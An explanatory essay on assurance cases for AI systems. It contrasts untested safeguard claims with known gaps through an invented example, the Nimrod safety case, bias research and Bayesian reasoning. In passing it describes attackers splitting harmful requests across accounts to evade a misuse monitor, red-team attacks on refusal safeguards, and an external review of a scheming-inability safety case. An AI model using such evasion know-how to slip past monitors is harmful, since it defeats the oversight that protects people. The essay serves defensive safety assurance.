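# Untested Claims and Missing Safeguards in AI Assurance Cases

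## What separates an untested safety claim from a known gap?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some stated property. When that property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, takes its definition from a 2007 UK Ministry of Defence standard, which calls for "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The method began in safety-critical engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that it has spread to machine-learning systems in cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and now to AI systems in general.

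In older methods of assurance, investigators studied accidents and authorities then prescribed practices to prevent them from happening again. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, grants that this works well for things like building codes, but it does not anticipate new kinds of failure. Even a modern guideline such as DO-178C, which sets 71 objectives for the most critical software on commercial aircraft, gives no explicit reason why meeting them makes the software safe. An assurance case has to give that reason in writing so that others can challenge it. Test results alone do not make a case, and *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) applies this point to AI agents.

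### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case starts from a top claim, the property that the author wants to establish. This claim is usually too broad for any single test, so the author breaks it into subclaims, and breaks those down again, until evidence such as a test report or inspection findings can bear directly on each one. For each claim, the author also gives a reasoning step that explains why the claim follows if everything beneath it is true. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls for these steps to be deductive wherever possible, so that true subclaims guarantee the claim above them. This often requires an extra subclaim that the list of subclaims is complete. For example, if an author argues that a machine is safe because hazards A and B are under control, the step holds only if there are no other hazards.

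A reviewer other than the author then has to decide whether to believe the argument. The reviewer may work in another department, at a regulator or elsewhere outside the organisation. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe their review of a published case for Google DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the case separately, then checked the logic of each step, weighed the evidence and wrote counter-cases, which are arguments for why the case might not justify deployment. Much of this kind of work is a search for defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt some part of the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calls a defeater rebutting if it is a reason to doubt the claim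 itself, undermining if it concerns the evidence, and undercutting if it concerns the inference from the evidence to the claim.

An assurance case cannot give an absolute guarantee because, as Rushby explains, engineers have finite resources and a potentially infinite range of circumstances and failures to explore. Hawkins and colleagues call any knowledge gap that prevents full confidence an assurance deficit. One of their examples is a program that nobody has analysed for infinite loops. They describe places like this, where the argument has no evidence, as "blind spots", and warn that the missing evidence could support the claim or count against it. Once an analyst finds a loop, the blind spot is gone and the program has a known fault that needs repair.

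### An example with three subclaims

In an invented example, a developer has deployed an AI model and makes the top claim that the model will not give meaningful help with a serious cyberattack. This claim depends on three subclaims.

- S1: refusals hold. The model turns down harmful requests that users send to it directly. Testers made 300 representative attempts to get such help, with 0 failures of the refusals.
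- S2: monitoring detects misuse spread over several accounts. An attacker could cut an attack into pieces that each look harmless and send every piece from a different account. A monitor is running, but nobody has ever tested whether it notices this.
- S3: requests that arrive through a third-party tool pass a misuse filter. An inspector looked for the filter and found none. The inspector then sent 20 trial requests through the tool, and all 20 went through.

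All three must be true for the top claim to follow, so S3 alone is enough to defeat it. Repairing S3 would not change S2. The reasoning step also needs a side claim that attackers have no fourth route, which the example assumes.

The closest published parallel is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which covers a hypothetical AI assistant. The assistant's safeguards include refusal training, classifiers that screen requests and answers, identity checks and account bans. A red team tries to defeat these safeguards and get harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long that takes. Because constant bans would disrupt the testing, the system doesn't ban anyone in the main evaluation. Instead, it tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. The developer sets the size of the penalty by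 having a separate red team find out how hard it is to get round the identity checks.

This design is sensible, but it means that a perfect result in the main evaluation has no bearing on whether bans work, because that evaluation excludes them. Similarly, a perfect result for S1 has no bearing on S2. The model could refuse all 300 direct requests even if the monitor for split-up attacks were useless, since none of those requests tested the monitor.

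### Five statuses of a claim

In the example, S1 is supported, S2 is untested and S3 is a known gap. A reviewer will also find claims that someone examined but did not settle, and doubts that someone examined and chose to tolerate.

| Status | What the record holds | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Relevant evidence that meets a standard set in advance | Reliance, within the conditions of the test |
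| Known gap | A finding that the safeguard is absent or fails | A fix, then a test of the fix |
| Inconclusive | Relevant evidence, too weak or too mixed to settle the claim | More evidence, or evidence of a better kind |
| Untested | No relevant evidence, for or against | A first test |
| Accepted as residual doubt | A doubt that somebody examined and accepted as posing negligible risk | A written reason and a named person who accepts it |

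A verdict of "supported" is narrower than it sounds, because zero failures in 300 attempts does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the attempts are independent and resemble real use, *n* attempts without a failure bound the failure rate below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at 95% confidence. For 300 attempts, the bound is 0.99%. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a so far unvalidated method for getting from test results to deployment decisions, gives 299 as the number of clean trials needed for a bound of 1 in 100, and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. Under this method, the developer fixes the highest tolerable failure rate before the test, and the claim counts as supported only if the bound is at or below that rate. In the example, 300 clean attempts would narrowly support S1 if the developer had fixed the rate at 1%, but would leave it inconclusive at 0.1%.

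A gap is known only when someone has found evidence that a safeguard is missing. For S3, the inspection alone would have been enough, and the trials support it. All 20 requests got through, which by the same arithmetic puts the share that get through above 86%. Under one of Srivastava's rules, a claim that humans oversee an AI agent is refuted if the reviewer is found to have no power to block or reverse what the agent does. If nobody has checked whether the reviewer has that power, the claim remains open.

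A claim can be untested despite extensive evidence if none of that evidence is relevant. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, the means by which engineers judge whether a test outcome is correct. The oracle has been extensively validated against the previous version of the system, but the requirements have changed slightly since then, and nobody knows how the oracle handles the changed ones. Good results on the old version are therefore about as likely with an unsound oracle as with a sound one, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence has no value. Similarly, a report that the monitor in S2 catches misuse from single accounts might be useful for other reasons, but it would not test S2.

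Existing schemes often merge untested and inconclusive claims. Srivastava uses one status, "unresolved", for every claim whose evidence, coverage or validity is inadequate. This is partly reasonable, since neither kind of claim deserves reliance, but the next steps differ. A first test of S2, with a few accounts and one split-up request, might be quick and could immediately show that the monitor does nothing. An inconclusive claim has already been tested, so the developer needs a larger sample or a different method, and may have learned from the first test which one. Hawkins and colleagues also describe ways to reduce a deficit without new evidence, such as changing the design or limiting the conditions of use.

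Residual doubt is the status most open to abuse, because an author can apply the label without doing any work. Bloomfield and Rushby reserve the label for doubts that people have examined and made a conscious decision about. For example, in a case for an insulin pump, Hawkins and colleagues accept the doubt that the word processor might have corrupted the design document, because no field reports describe such a defect and tests of the pump itself would expose an error in the document. For a safety-critical system, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues expect someone to have assessed, communicated and accepted the risk behind each remaining doubt. In the DeepMind case, they found that the developer had listed defeaters to its own argument but had neither quantified the risks nor explained why they were acceptable. S2 could not qualify as a residual doubt as it stands, because nobody has examined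 the monitor and so nobody can say that the doubt is negligible.

If the developer installs the missing filter, S3 changes from a known gap to an untested claim, because Srivastava treats every such intervention as a new claim that needs its own evidence. Srivastava grades safeguards on four levels: the safeguard exists, somebody has reviewed its design, its measured performance meets a threshold set in advance, and an independent party has verified the measurements. The monitor in S2 is at the first level, and the filter in S3 is below it because it is not yet installed. A supported claim can also lose its status. If the developer replaces the model, the 300 attempts describe a system that is no longer in use, and under Srivastava's rules a claim reverts to unresolved when its evidence becomes invalid.

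Engineers' existing tools can already record part of this distinction. The Object Management Group's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, v2.2*, a standard format for assurance cases, gives each claim a flag. "needsSupport" marks a claim that still lacks evidence or argument, and "defeated" marks one that counter-evidence or counter-argument has overturned, so S2 and S3 would carry different flags. An inconclusive claim would have to share "needsSupport" with S2, and there is no flag for a doubt that somebody has accepted. The nearest is "assumed", which means that the author takes the claim as true without support. The default is also a weakness, because a new claim starts as "asserted". If the author records S2 without changing the flag, it looks the same as S1. Version 2.3 has been the formal standard since October 2023, and a beta of version 2.4 followed in September 2026, according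 to the Object Management Group's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026).

### Two ways to misread an untested claim

It is easy to mistakenly count S2 as safe because, like S1, it has no known failures. Srivastava warns that "unresolved is not synonymous with safe". S1 had no failures in 300 attempts, whereas S2 was never tested, but a summary that lists only failures will not show this difference. A reviewer who passes S2 on this basis has approved a safeguard that may never have worked.

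The opposite error is to count S2 as proven unsafe. The developer may then rebuild a monitor that was working or withdraw a sound system. Bloomfield and Rushby warn of excessive conservatism that ends in the rejection of good systems. The record also becomes misleading, because a later reader will think that somebody saw the monitor fail and may close the item once engineers have rebuilt it, even though S2 is still untested. People who work on safety may be slow to object to this error because it looks like caution.

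Both S2 and S3 may rule out deployment on a given day. Srivastava's rules bar a developer from deploying with a refuted material claim or while a claim tied to a high-consequence harm remains unresolved. The distinction matters for what happens next, not for that day's decision. For S3, an engineer needs to build a filter, but for S2, a tester first needs to find out whether anything has to be built.

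### Chance and missing knowledge

The five statuses reflect two kinds of uncertainty that ordinary speech doesn't distinguish. Bloomfield and Rushby explain them with a coin. If someone tosses a fair coin 100 times, the number of heads is uncertain, though it will usually fall between 40 and 60. They call this aleatory uncertainty, or uncertainty in the world. If the coin is unfamiliar, it may also not be fair. This adds epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about the world, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Tossing the coin many times reduces the epistemic uncertainty but doesn't make the next toss predictable.

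S1 contains both an untested claim and a known gap. A model that failed once in every 200 attempts on average would still get through 300 attempts without failing about 22% of the time by chance. The test therefore gives only a bound on the failure rate, which more attempts would tighten.

The uncertainty about S2 is mostly a lack of knowledge. If the monitor catches nine in ten attacks that are spread over several accounts, whether it catches the next one is a matter of chance, and a developer who knew that rate could plan around it. But the developer has made no observations that favour a rate of nine in ten over a rate of zero. S3 involves little uncertainty of either kind, because there is no filter to check any request. It is the worst finding of the three subclaims, and also the one the developer knows most about.

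### Four ways to record confidence

Philosophers and safety engineers have several ways to record how far the evidence justifies a claim, and four of them are relevant to S2. Bayesian confidence gives the claim a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. Imprecise probability uses a range or set of probabilities instead of a single number. Baconian grading records how many of an ordered series of relevant tests the claim has passed. In the elimination of defeaters, the author works through a list of reasons to doubt the case, answering each one or openly accepting it as a residual doubt.

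## Why do reviewers count untested claims as safe?

A reviewer who asked whether anyone had tested the monitor in S2 would get a clear answer, but reviewers might never ask. The claim may be deep in a long document, or the reviewer may assume that a colleague has dealt with it. The best-documented example comes from military aviation, where an official inquiry traced how a safety case full of unfinished entries was approved. There is less evidence on how people read such documents, and most of the experiments used other tasks.

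### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot air duct low in the fuselage.

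Three organisations worked on the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" when it handed over its work. The two groups overlapped, and the fire hazard from the duct, H73, was in both.

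The labels do not match the five statuses exactly, because some open hazards may have had partial evidence. But Haddon-Cave found that nobody had properly assessed H73, so a claim that the duct posed an acceptable risk was untested, or close to it.

BAE Systems gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. Many of the entries for these hazards contained only a vague recommendation for further work. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team did not read the reports carefully. Haddon-Cave's later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), described the sign-off as taking place "during a PowerPoint session on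 a warm afternoon".

The project team then assessed the outstanding risks itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". A later reader would have assumed that someone had examined the remaining doubt and accepted it, but no one had examined it. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised.

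The labels "Open" and "Unclassified" were accurate, but they did not protect anyone because the people who approved the work relied on what they heard in meetings. An accurate status for S2 would likewise not help a reviewer who saw only a summary. Reading a whole case properly takes a long time, as the external review of the DeepMind case showed.

Other parts of the Nimrod case looked finished but were wrong. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which uses the Nimrod as a warning to people writing new cases, lists several. One entry relied on a fire detection and suppression system in the bay where the fire started, but the bay had neither. Like S3, this was a gap that an inspection would have revealed, but the record showed a working safeguard. The manual adds that such a false claim could discourage anyone from investigating the fire hazard further, since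 the supposed system would seem a strong defence.

Another entry listed the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling as one in a million flying hours. But the RAF had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988 and one a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006. Maintenance staff could have corrected the figure, but according to Haddon-Cave, none of the engineers or aircrew at the Nimrod's home base helped write the case, and very few knew it existed.

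Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on a shared belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was some evidence of safety, since a very dangerous aircraft would probably have shown problems sooner, but it was weak evidence about H73. The manufacturer had added the permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment only in about 1989, and the RAF had begun to use the aircraft more heavily in the late 1990s. Much of the record therefore came from flights without this equipment or from a period of lighter use. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), an earlier speech, also describes a culture that rewarded conformity over awkward questions.

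The Nimrod case is direct evidence about assurance reviewers, but it is a single example that became known only because an aircraft crashed, so it cannot show how often reviewers accept untested claims. The investigators also knew which hazard to look for, while the original reviewers did not.

The problem seems to have been wider. Haddon-Cave listed a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases in general, including audits that looked at the process and neglected the substance. A former railway inspector had earlier told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

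Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose article on the subject Haddon-Cave recommended, described one way this can happen even when the author hides nothing. In a diagram of the argument, the author writes that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and cites the hazard log as evidence. A reader who does not open the log sees a claim with a source. In the invented example, the author would write that every route for misuse has a safeguard and cite the test records, which would contain 300 successful refusals for S1 and nothing for S2.

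### When the missing item is not on the page

The Nimrod's reviewers could have found the open hazards by reading the reports. A hazard is harder to find if the author leaves it out altogether. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how well people allow for such omissions. They used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes, for a car that would not start.

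The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine trouble and vandalism. A seventh branch covered all other problems. Participants estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Other participants did the same with a pruned tree, from which the researchers had removed three of the named branches.

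Cars fail just as often when branches are missing from the diagram, so the failures from those branches should have been counted under "all other problems", but most of them were not.

| Branches removed | "All other problems" should have been | Participants' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.8% |
| Starting system, ignition system, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine trouble | 61.1% | 22.7% |

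The expected figures come from the group that saw the full tree. That group attributed 39% of failures to the branches missing from the first pruned tree and 7.8% to the catch-all branch, so the catch-all branch should have risen to 46.8%. It rose by only 6.2 points, about a sixth of the missing share. In the second pruned tree, it gained a little over a quarter of the missing share. Participants gave the rest to the branches they could still see. Experienced car mechanics also underestimated the catch-all branch, and Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo later found the same bias among hospitality managers in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988).

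Later researchers disagreed about why this happened. In *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm* (1988), Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued that participants may have read the remaining branches more broadly, to include causes from the missing ones. Someone who sees no branch for the starting system might reasonably count a faulty starter motor as a battery problem. In that case the participant has not forgotten the cause, and the low figure for "all other problems" exaggerates how much participants neglected the missing causes.

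Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test three explanations, which they called availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that people judge a cause less likely when it does not come easily to mind. Ambiguity means that people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, as Hirt and Castellan argued. Credibility is how far people trust the tree, since a reader may assume that whoever drew it included every important cause.

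These explanations call for different remedies. A reviewer who cannot think of missing hazards needs a list from another source, such as accident records. A reviewer who trusts the author's list too much needs a reason to doubt it, which a colleague assigned to argue against the case may provide.

An assurance case also has a catch-all like "all other problems". In the example, it is the side claim that attackers have no fourth route. If reviewers behave like the participants in the experiment, they will think too little about what this claim has to cover. The experiment is less relevant to S2, because S2 is listed under its own label. It would apply more closely if the author had dropped S2 from the list and left the top claim unchanged.

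All of these findings come from other tasks. Participants estimated how common various faults were, and nobody asked them to approve a system or search for gaps. A trained reviewer might therefore do better, but the results for mechanics and managers suggest that knowing the subject is not enough.

Omission neglect is the failure to notice or allow for missing information. In *Remembering Less and Inferring More* (1991), David Sanbonmatsu, Frank Kardes and Carol Sansone had participants read a product description that left out an attribute, then judge that attribute either immediately or after a delay. Those who judged after a delay drew stronger conclusions about it. A reviewer who reads a case in March and votes on it in April might similarly remember a good overall impression and forget that the monitor had no test results. This extrapolates from consumer judgments, and written notes would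 give a reviewer some protection.

One-sided information can bias people's judgments even when they know it is one-sided. For *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence* (1996), Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Amos Tversky gave people material from legal disputes and asked them to predict how jurors would decide. Some participants knew they were seeing only one party's arguments. Their predictions still leaned towards that party, and they were more confident but generally less accurate than participants who had seen both sides. Asking them to judge the strength of the other side's case reduced the bias without removing it.

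A reviewer is in a similar position to the jurors because an assurance case normally comes from the organisation that wants approval. The comparison is imperfect because jurors' decisions differ from engineering judgments and a reviewer can send the author questions. But it gives some support to writing counter-cases, as the external reviewers did for the DeepMind case.

### How practitioners gain confidence

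Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 practitioners, 16 of whom had reviewed cases, with an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. All 19 relied on review by peers or independent reviewers. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists.

Whether a reviewer notices an untested claim depends largely on what the review involves. Only five of the 19 described going through the argument step by step and asking whether each claim follows from those beneath it. They usually contrasted this with reviews that look for errors in spelling, grammar or notation. A reviewer looking only for those errors would pass S2 if it contained none. A step-by-step reviewer could also pass it by checking only the logic, because the top claim does follow if S1, S2 and S3 are all true. To catch the problem, reviewers also need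 to check the evidence under each claim at the bottom of the argument.

Checklists have a similar weakness. One participant described using them to make sure a case covers the key topics in each area. S2 covers misuse spread over several accounts, so a reviewer could tick that box even though nobody has tested the monitor. One interviewee was uneasy about how much the field relies on peer review.

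Of 19 practitioners, 13 had a negative opinion of methods that put numbers on confidence, one had a positive opinion, two had no opinion, and three gave unclear answers. Some objected that the inputs to the calculation are hard to justify, or that two experts might choose quite different ones. Others feared that managers would trust a figure because engineers rightly trust figures elsewhere. Diemert and colleagues report the view that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number".

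This last worry applies directly to S2. A reviewer has to ask what to do next about a claim marked "untested", but may not ask if it is marked "0.8". However, only two of the interview participants had used a numerical method on a real system. One was the only supporter, who found that experts could react to a provisional figure more easily than they could produce one from nothing. The other's opinion was unclear. The interviews therefore show that practitioners distrust numerical methods, but they are poor evidence of how well the methods work.

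The interviews also suggest why gaps remain even when people know how to look for them. Thirteen participants named the extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence, and one said that managers see it as a delay to the project. Seven described problems of safety culture, such as avoiding an assessment because its results might be unwelcome and require more work. Fourteen used the results of confidence assessments to communicate with decision-makers and other stakeholders, but only six used them to support a decision to deploy.

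These findings do concern assurance reviewers directly, but the researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, and the participants described their own habits. The researchers did not test how many participants would approve a case containing an untested claim, so the study cannot show how often any kind of review misses one.

### Confirmation bias and Leveson's criticism

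Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes and to give it too much weight. In an assurance case, it can begin with the author's instructions. An engineer who has to show that a system is safe will naturally collect successful tests. The engineer then sees a claim with no evidence as one whose support has yet to be found, and may not consider whether the claim is false.

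In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis, where they start from an accident and look for ways it could happen. She also objected that there was little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

Haddon-Cave agreed with part of her diagnosis. He called many military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" because their authors argued that a platform was safe without examining what might make it unsafe. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" to keep attention on managing risk. He also cited Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid, who wanted authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" and to point out where more work was needed. But Haddon-Cave did not want to abolish safety cases, which he described in his 2017 speech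 as "invaluable" when properly used.

Practitioners who defend assurance cases accept that the bias exists. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), written by engineers and academics in the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club, has a chapter on avoiding this bias. The guidance allows authors to include claims that have no evidence yet, which it calls aspirational, because a case develops along with the system. It also calls for critical review and a deliberate search for counter-evidence, so that these claims do not become self-fulfilling. Until that evidence exists, an argument may be logically valid, but the case as a whole is not sound.

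Under these rules, the developer could put S2 in the case from the start, but would have to test the monitor in ways that might show it failing. The guidance permits an assertion without evidence if practitioners in the field would find it self-evident. An author could misuse this exception for S2 by saying that a monitor obviously detects misuse. A careful reviewer should refuse the exception, because it is far from obvious that the monitor can connect harmless-looking requests from separate accounts.

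The reply is reasonable, but the evidence that critical review overcomes the bias is thin. One of Diemert and colleagues' interviewees had worked on safety cases for several releases of a product. When the team first systematically tried to doubt its own argument, it found about 25 problems it had not seen before, around 12 of which had no easy fix. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and any fresh look at the case might have found some of them.

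Leveson's remedy would not have been enough for the Nimrod either. BAE Systems had listed the fire risk from the duct as a hazard, although the safety case missed how overflowing fuel could reach the duct. The company then left the hazard open, and the people who approved the work did not follow it up. Even when an author sets out to find dangers, a reviewer still needs to check whether each one was resolved.

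In its guidance, the working group asks authors to report any deficiencies, "whether in known performance or in the evidence of performance", which at least gives that reviewer something to check. In the example, the missing filter in S3 is a deficiency in known performance, and the untested monitor in S2 is a deficiency in the evidence of performance.

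## What does a single probability say about an untested claim?

A reviewer who knows that the monitor in S2 is untested may still have to assign a probability to the claim about it, because many methods for assessing a case begin by assigning one to every claim. In the Bayesian approach, this probability is a degree of belief. The reviewer starts with a prior probability, which is how likely the claim seems before the evidence, and uses the evidence to revise it to a posterior probability.

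The rule for this revision is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1, and a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9. For a claim C and evidence E, Bayes' rule is:

posterior odds of C = prior odds of C × P(E | C) / P(E | not-C)

P(E | C) is the probability of getting evidence E if claim C is true, and P(E | not-C) is the probability of getting it if C is false. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio. The evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1.

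Suppose a tester sends the monitor one attack split over several accounts. A working monitor would catch it 90% of the time, and a broken one would catch it 10% of the time by luck. If the monitor catches the attack, the likelihood ratio is 9. A reviewer who started with a probability of 0.5 that the monitor works moves from odds of 1 to odds of 9, a probability of 0.9.

Nobody has run this test. The record for S2 would be empty whether or not the monitor worked, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior equals the prior. A reviewer who started at 0.5 stays there, and a more trusting colleague stays at 0.9, the same figure the first reviewer would have reached after a successful test. Someone who sees only the 0.9 cannot tell whether it came from a test or from a general trust in monitors.

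### When a clean record counts as evidence

The developer might object that S2 has some support, since nobody has ever seen the monitor miss a split-up attack. Logicians call this an argument from ignorance, and textbooks list it as a fallacy. A typical example is the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. But people readily accept the same kind of argument for a drug's safety when many trials have found no side effects.

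Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, proposed that the textbook examples are weak arguments, not unsound ones. In a follow-up, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, described the strength of such an argument in terms of two properties of the test. Sensitivity, *n*, is the probability that the test exposes a fault if there is one. Selectivity, *l*, is the probability of a clean result if there is no fault. If *h* is the prior probability of a fault, then after a clean result the probability that there is no fault is:

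*l*(1 − *h*) / [*l*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *n*)*h*]

For S2, assuming a prior of 0.5 and a selectivity of 0.95, a clean result on a test with split-up attacks raises the probability that the monitor is sound to about 0.90 if the test would expose 90% of faulty monitors. If the test instead uses misuse from single accounts, a monitor that cannot connect accounts would pass 95% of the time, just like one that can. The sensitivity is then only 0.05, and the probability stays at 0.5 however many times the test is repeated with clean results.

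Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that absence of evidence is evidence of absence if someone searched and the search was more likely to find something when there was something to find. He therefore criticises the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". For example, a lack of bear tracks in the snow is evidence that no bear has visited a cabin, but a person who never looks outside will see no tracks whether or not a bear has visited. Similarly, if nobody has looked for a drug's side effects, there is not even slight evidence that it has none. Looking for tracks is also worthless if a friend at the cabin covers up every one. The philosopher Elliott Sober, who wrote in 2009 about absent evidence in debates over fossils and fine-tuning, also uses the likelihood ratio to measure the strength of evidence, but notes that other measures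 would need other definitions.

A lack of alerts from the monitor is easy to misread in this way. Suppose the monitor has run for six months without reporting a split-up attack. A broken monitor that never raises an alert would produce this result with probability 1. A working monitor would produce it only if there were no such attacks or it missed them all. If the probability of that is 0.7, the likelihood ratio is 0.7, and the probability that the monitor works falls from 0.5 to 0.41. The six months without a report are therefore weak evidence that the monitor is broken.

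A reviewer may also not know whether a blank entry in a test record means that nobody ran a test. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a staff picnic whose organiser reports that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". If everyone has replied, Smith is coming, but if nobody has, the remark doesn't show whether he is. Having a complete set of replies is an example of epistemic closure. In one of their experiments, 72 undergraduates judged short arguments that relied on a library catalogue, a train timetable, a newspaper archive or hospital notes. Participants always found an explicit positive statement more convincing than silence, but how much they concluded from silence depended on the source. Because the participants were students judging short arguments, the result is weak evidence of how engineers read test records.

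Hahn later used epistemic closure to explain why faint praise can lower a reader's opinion. The reader assumes that a referee with anything better to say would have said it. A blank entry for S2 can have the same effect. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 40% chance that somebody accurately tested the monitor, and that the author would report a pass but leave out a failure. A blank entry then has a probability of 0.6 if the monitor works and 1 if it doesn't, so seeing one lowers the reviewer's confidence that the monitor works from 0.5 to 0.375. If the author writes "not tested" and the reviewer believes it, the likelihood ratio goes back to 1. An honest developer therefore has a self-interested reason to record S2 as untested.

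Some arguments from ignorance concern missing reasons instead of missing test results. In *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, Eva and Hartmann (2017) discuss someone who leaves a fan on overnight because there is no good reason to think it dangerous. They prove that failing to find an argument for a claim can count against it if, among other conditions, finding one is more likely when more exist. They also point out that the reasoning works equally well in the other direction. The developer has found no reason to think that the monitor fails, but also none to think that it works. If nobody has looked for either kind of reason, having more reasons to find doesn't make finding one more likely, so the developer can conclude nothing.

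### Failure rates instead of yes or no

In practice, safeguards fail some of the time, although the example has so far assumed that the monitor either works or doesn't. The developer in the example set the highest failure rate it would tolerate before testing. A Bayesian can treat the failure rate as unknown and spread probability over all values from 0 to 1. A uniform prior spreads it evenly.

The usual tool for this is the beta distribution, a family of curves with two parameters. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), and each failure adds 1 to *a* while each success adds 1 to *b*. S1 had 300 successes and no failures, so its distribution is Beta(1, 301), with a mean failure rate of 1/302. S2 stays at Beta(1, 1). The table also includes an invented safeguard that failed half of its trials.

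| Safeguard | Failures / trials | Mean failure rate | 5% chance it is below | 95% chance it is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: refusals | 0 / 300 | 0.0033 | 0.0002 | 0.0099 |
| S2: monitor | none run | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Comparison safeguard | 10 / 20 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| S3: missing filter | 20 / 20 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.998 |

The result for S1 is less impressive than its mean suggests. With this prior, the probability that the next 300 attempts will also produce no failures is 301/601, or about 50%. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the same rule for hours of testing. After *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* hours without one is about even.

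S2 and the comparison safeguard both have a mean of 0.5, so a reviewer who sees only that number might treat them alike, although one is untested and the other has failed ten times.

A more optimistic prior can rank an untested safeguard above one that usually worked in trials. Suppose an engineer feels that monitors usually work and chooses Beta(1, 9). The untested monitor S2 then has a mean failure rate of 0.10. With the same prior, a safeguard that failed 4 of 20 trials has a mean failure rate of 5/30, or about 0.167, so it ranks below S2.

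This ranking can be rational. If the developer had to choose one of the two immediately, and the prior reflected real knowledge of similar monitors, the mean would be a sensible guide to which was less likely to fail on the next attack. But an assurance case should also show what supports its claims, and nothing in the developer's record supports the 0.10. A uniform prior becomes Beta(1, 9) after eight clean trials, so the engineer has in effect credited the monitor with eight successes that never happened.

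### The case for reporting the whole distribution

A Bayesian would reply that the mean is a poor summary and that the developer should report the whole distribution. With a uniform prior, the whole distribution clearly distinguishes the two safeguards. Its middle 90% runs from 0.05 to 0.95 for S2, but only from 0.33 to 0.67 for the comparison safeguard.

Ten clean trials would cut the mean for S2 from 0.50 to 0.08, but would cut the mean for the comparison safeguard only to 0.34. They would hardly change the mean for S1. The distributions therefore show that the developer would learn far more from the first few tests of S2 than from another batch for S1.

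The reply is weaker with the optimistic prior. The middle 90% then runs from 0.006 to 0.283 for the untested monitor and from 0.07 to 0.288 for the safeguard that failed four times. Even a cautious reviewer who compared only the upper limits would rank the untested monitor slightly ahead. Eight real successes with a uniform prior would produce exactly the same curve as the untested monitor's, so a reader cannot tell from the curve alone whether anyone ran a test. The reader would also need the prior and the number of trials.

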